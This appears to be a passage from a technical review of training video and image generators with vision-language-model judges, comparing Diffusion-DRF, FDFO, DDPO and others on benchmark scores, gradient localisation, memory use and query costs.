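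Training ran on 16 A100 GPUs with 80 GB each and one video per GPU. To fit training in memory, the developers used a lighter decoder, gave the VLM 10 of the video's 49 frames, turned on gradient checkpointing, and sent the gradient through only the last four of 25 steps. Peak memory was still 75 GB. Sending the gradient through one step instead of four cut peak memory to 56 GB but lowered the score on VBench-2.0, a benchmark for video generators, from 55.38 to 53.16. With three steps, the score was 55.05.

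| Training | Overall | Creativity | Physics | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.99 | 53.79 | 48.40 | – |
| Gradient of PickScore | 49.62 | 35.97 | 51.13 | – |
| Flow-DPO, on preference pairs | 50.27 | 46.77 | 54.78 | – |
| Flow-GRPO | 50.64 | 44.71 | 54.37 | 167 |
| Gradient of VideoAlign, a learned video scorer | 53.55 | 49.64 | 54.26 | 50 |
| Diffusion-DRF, one yes/no question | 53.70 | 52.70 | 55.61 | – |
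| Diffusion-DRF, full version | 55.38 | 54.58 | 56.85 | 158 |

The overall score is the mean of five categories, two of which appear here. Physics accounts for about 70% of the full version's gain. Every method improved physics, including those that made the model worse overall. The developers reported each method's best checkpoint on this benchmark. Three runs of the full version averaged 55.44, with a standard deviation of 0.26, so its lead is larger than chance would explain. The simple version's lead over VideoAlign is small enough to be chance, although *Diffusion-DRF* calls it significant.

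The gain depends on both the explanations and the real videos. The score was 53.02 with neither, 53.15 with explanations alone, and 53.30 with real videos alone, all close to the original model's score. Pairing questions with explanations from other videos lowered the score to 52.47, which shows that the content of the explanations matters, not just their length.

The simple version used a VLM with no further training, and its score still rose and then declined, as VideoAlign's did. The full version used the same VLM with more detailed feedback and kept improving for longer, but it also collapsed after about 3,000 steps. The developers suspect that learned scorers such as VideoAlign fail because training a general model to output one number weakens its understanding of video, but these results make a lack of detail in the feedback the more likely cause.

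### Does the gradient find the fault?

Advocates of VLM gradients argue that a gradient shows which parts of a picture are wrong, which a score can't do. Critics argue that the gradient favors whatever change raises the judge's score, whether or not people would call it an improvement.

Diffusion-DRF tests whether the gradient concentrates on the flawed parts of a video, using 200 clips damaged with blur, noise or frozen frames. The damage took up about 10% of each clip and received 25% of the gradient, 2.5 times as much as an even spread would give. When the judge gave answers without explanations, the ratio was 1.3. When captions left out the background, the gradient from questions about the prompt concentrated on damage in the foreground (a ratio of 2.34) but hardly on damage in the background (1.05). The gradient from questions about physics and quality concentrated on both.

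So the gradient contains information about location, at least with detailed questions and answers. But three-quarters of it still falls outside the damaged area, and blur is easier to locate than a missing third car because blur is already in the picture. A gradient that is large in the right place may also point towards the wrong change.

When Luo and colleagues used a red line to show how thick a cartoon's outlines should be, the generator sometimes made the outlines red as well. Diffusion-DRF had similar trouble when it trained the generator on only one of its three groups of questions. The generator then always scored lower than it had before training, with overall scores between 51.81 and 52.45.

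A generator can learn to exploit the judge without its gradient. DDPO's generator, trained on scores alone, learned to misspell "six" above its turtles. Using the gradient doesn't necessarily help either. McAllister and colleagues replaced FDFO's estimated direction with the true gradient of their combined reward, computed through both PickScore and the VLM. On the independent measure of match to the prompt, the true gradient reached 83.73 at best and the estimate 84.25. After 200 epochs, the scores were 81.47 and 82.13. Carrying the gradient back through the sampling steps as well did much worse, at 68.78. The test covers one generator, and FDFO's developers had tuned their method for the estimate, but it compares the two signals on a current flow model with the same reward, and the true gradient did not improve the results.

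Diffusion-DRF's human study is the best evidence that people notice an improvement. Sixteen people compared its videos with the original model's for 200 prompts. They preferred Diffusion-DRF's 29% of the time and the original's 17%, and called the rest a tie. They judged only whether the video matched the prompt, so the study doesn't rule out that Diffusion-DRF's videos look worse. It also didn't include any rival method.

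### What a query costs

A yes/no query needs the VLM's probabilities for only one token. A judge that writes 200 tokens of reasoning takes 200 steps through the model, so it is much slower, even though it processes the picture only once. In DDPO's experiments, LLaVA ran on eight A100 GPUs. If all eight were busy for the four hours that 50,000 pictures took, each description took about 2.3 GPU-seconds.

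When generation is slow, the judge adds little to training time. Diffusion-DRF took 23.7 seconds per training step with almost five questions to the judge per video, while VideoAlign took 22.5 seconds with a single verdict. Flow-GRPO took 75 seconds because it generates a group of videos for each prompt.

Memory is a harder limit for gradient methods. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the generator took 44 GB and the VLM 21 GB, which fits on one 80 GB GPU. Gemma 3 27B would need about 54 GB for its weights alone, at two bytes per weight. Methods that need only scores can use a much larger judge because they can run it on a separate machine, as Black and colleagues did.

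Whether a method can use a closed model as the judge depends on the price per query. The next table assumes an illustrative price of a tenth of a cent per image scored. The query counts come from the experiments described earlier.

| Method | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best of ten | 10 per picture | $0.01 per picture |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 20 per picture | $0.02 per picture |
| Demon, 16 candidates at 16 steps | 256 per picture | $0.26 per picture |
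| SVDD | about 1,000 per picture | $1 per picture |
| DDPO, 50,000 pictures | 50,000 in total | $50 |
| FDFO, 200 rounds | 172,800 in total | $173 |
| Labelling Pick-a-Pic for Diffusion-DPO | 928,068 in total | $928 |

Asking five questions per picture would multiply these costs by up to five. The queries for training would still cost little compared with the GPU time, and the trained generator needs no further queries. At this price, the queries for FDFO's 200 rounds cost as much as those for choosing the best of ten candidates for each of about 17,000 pictures.
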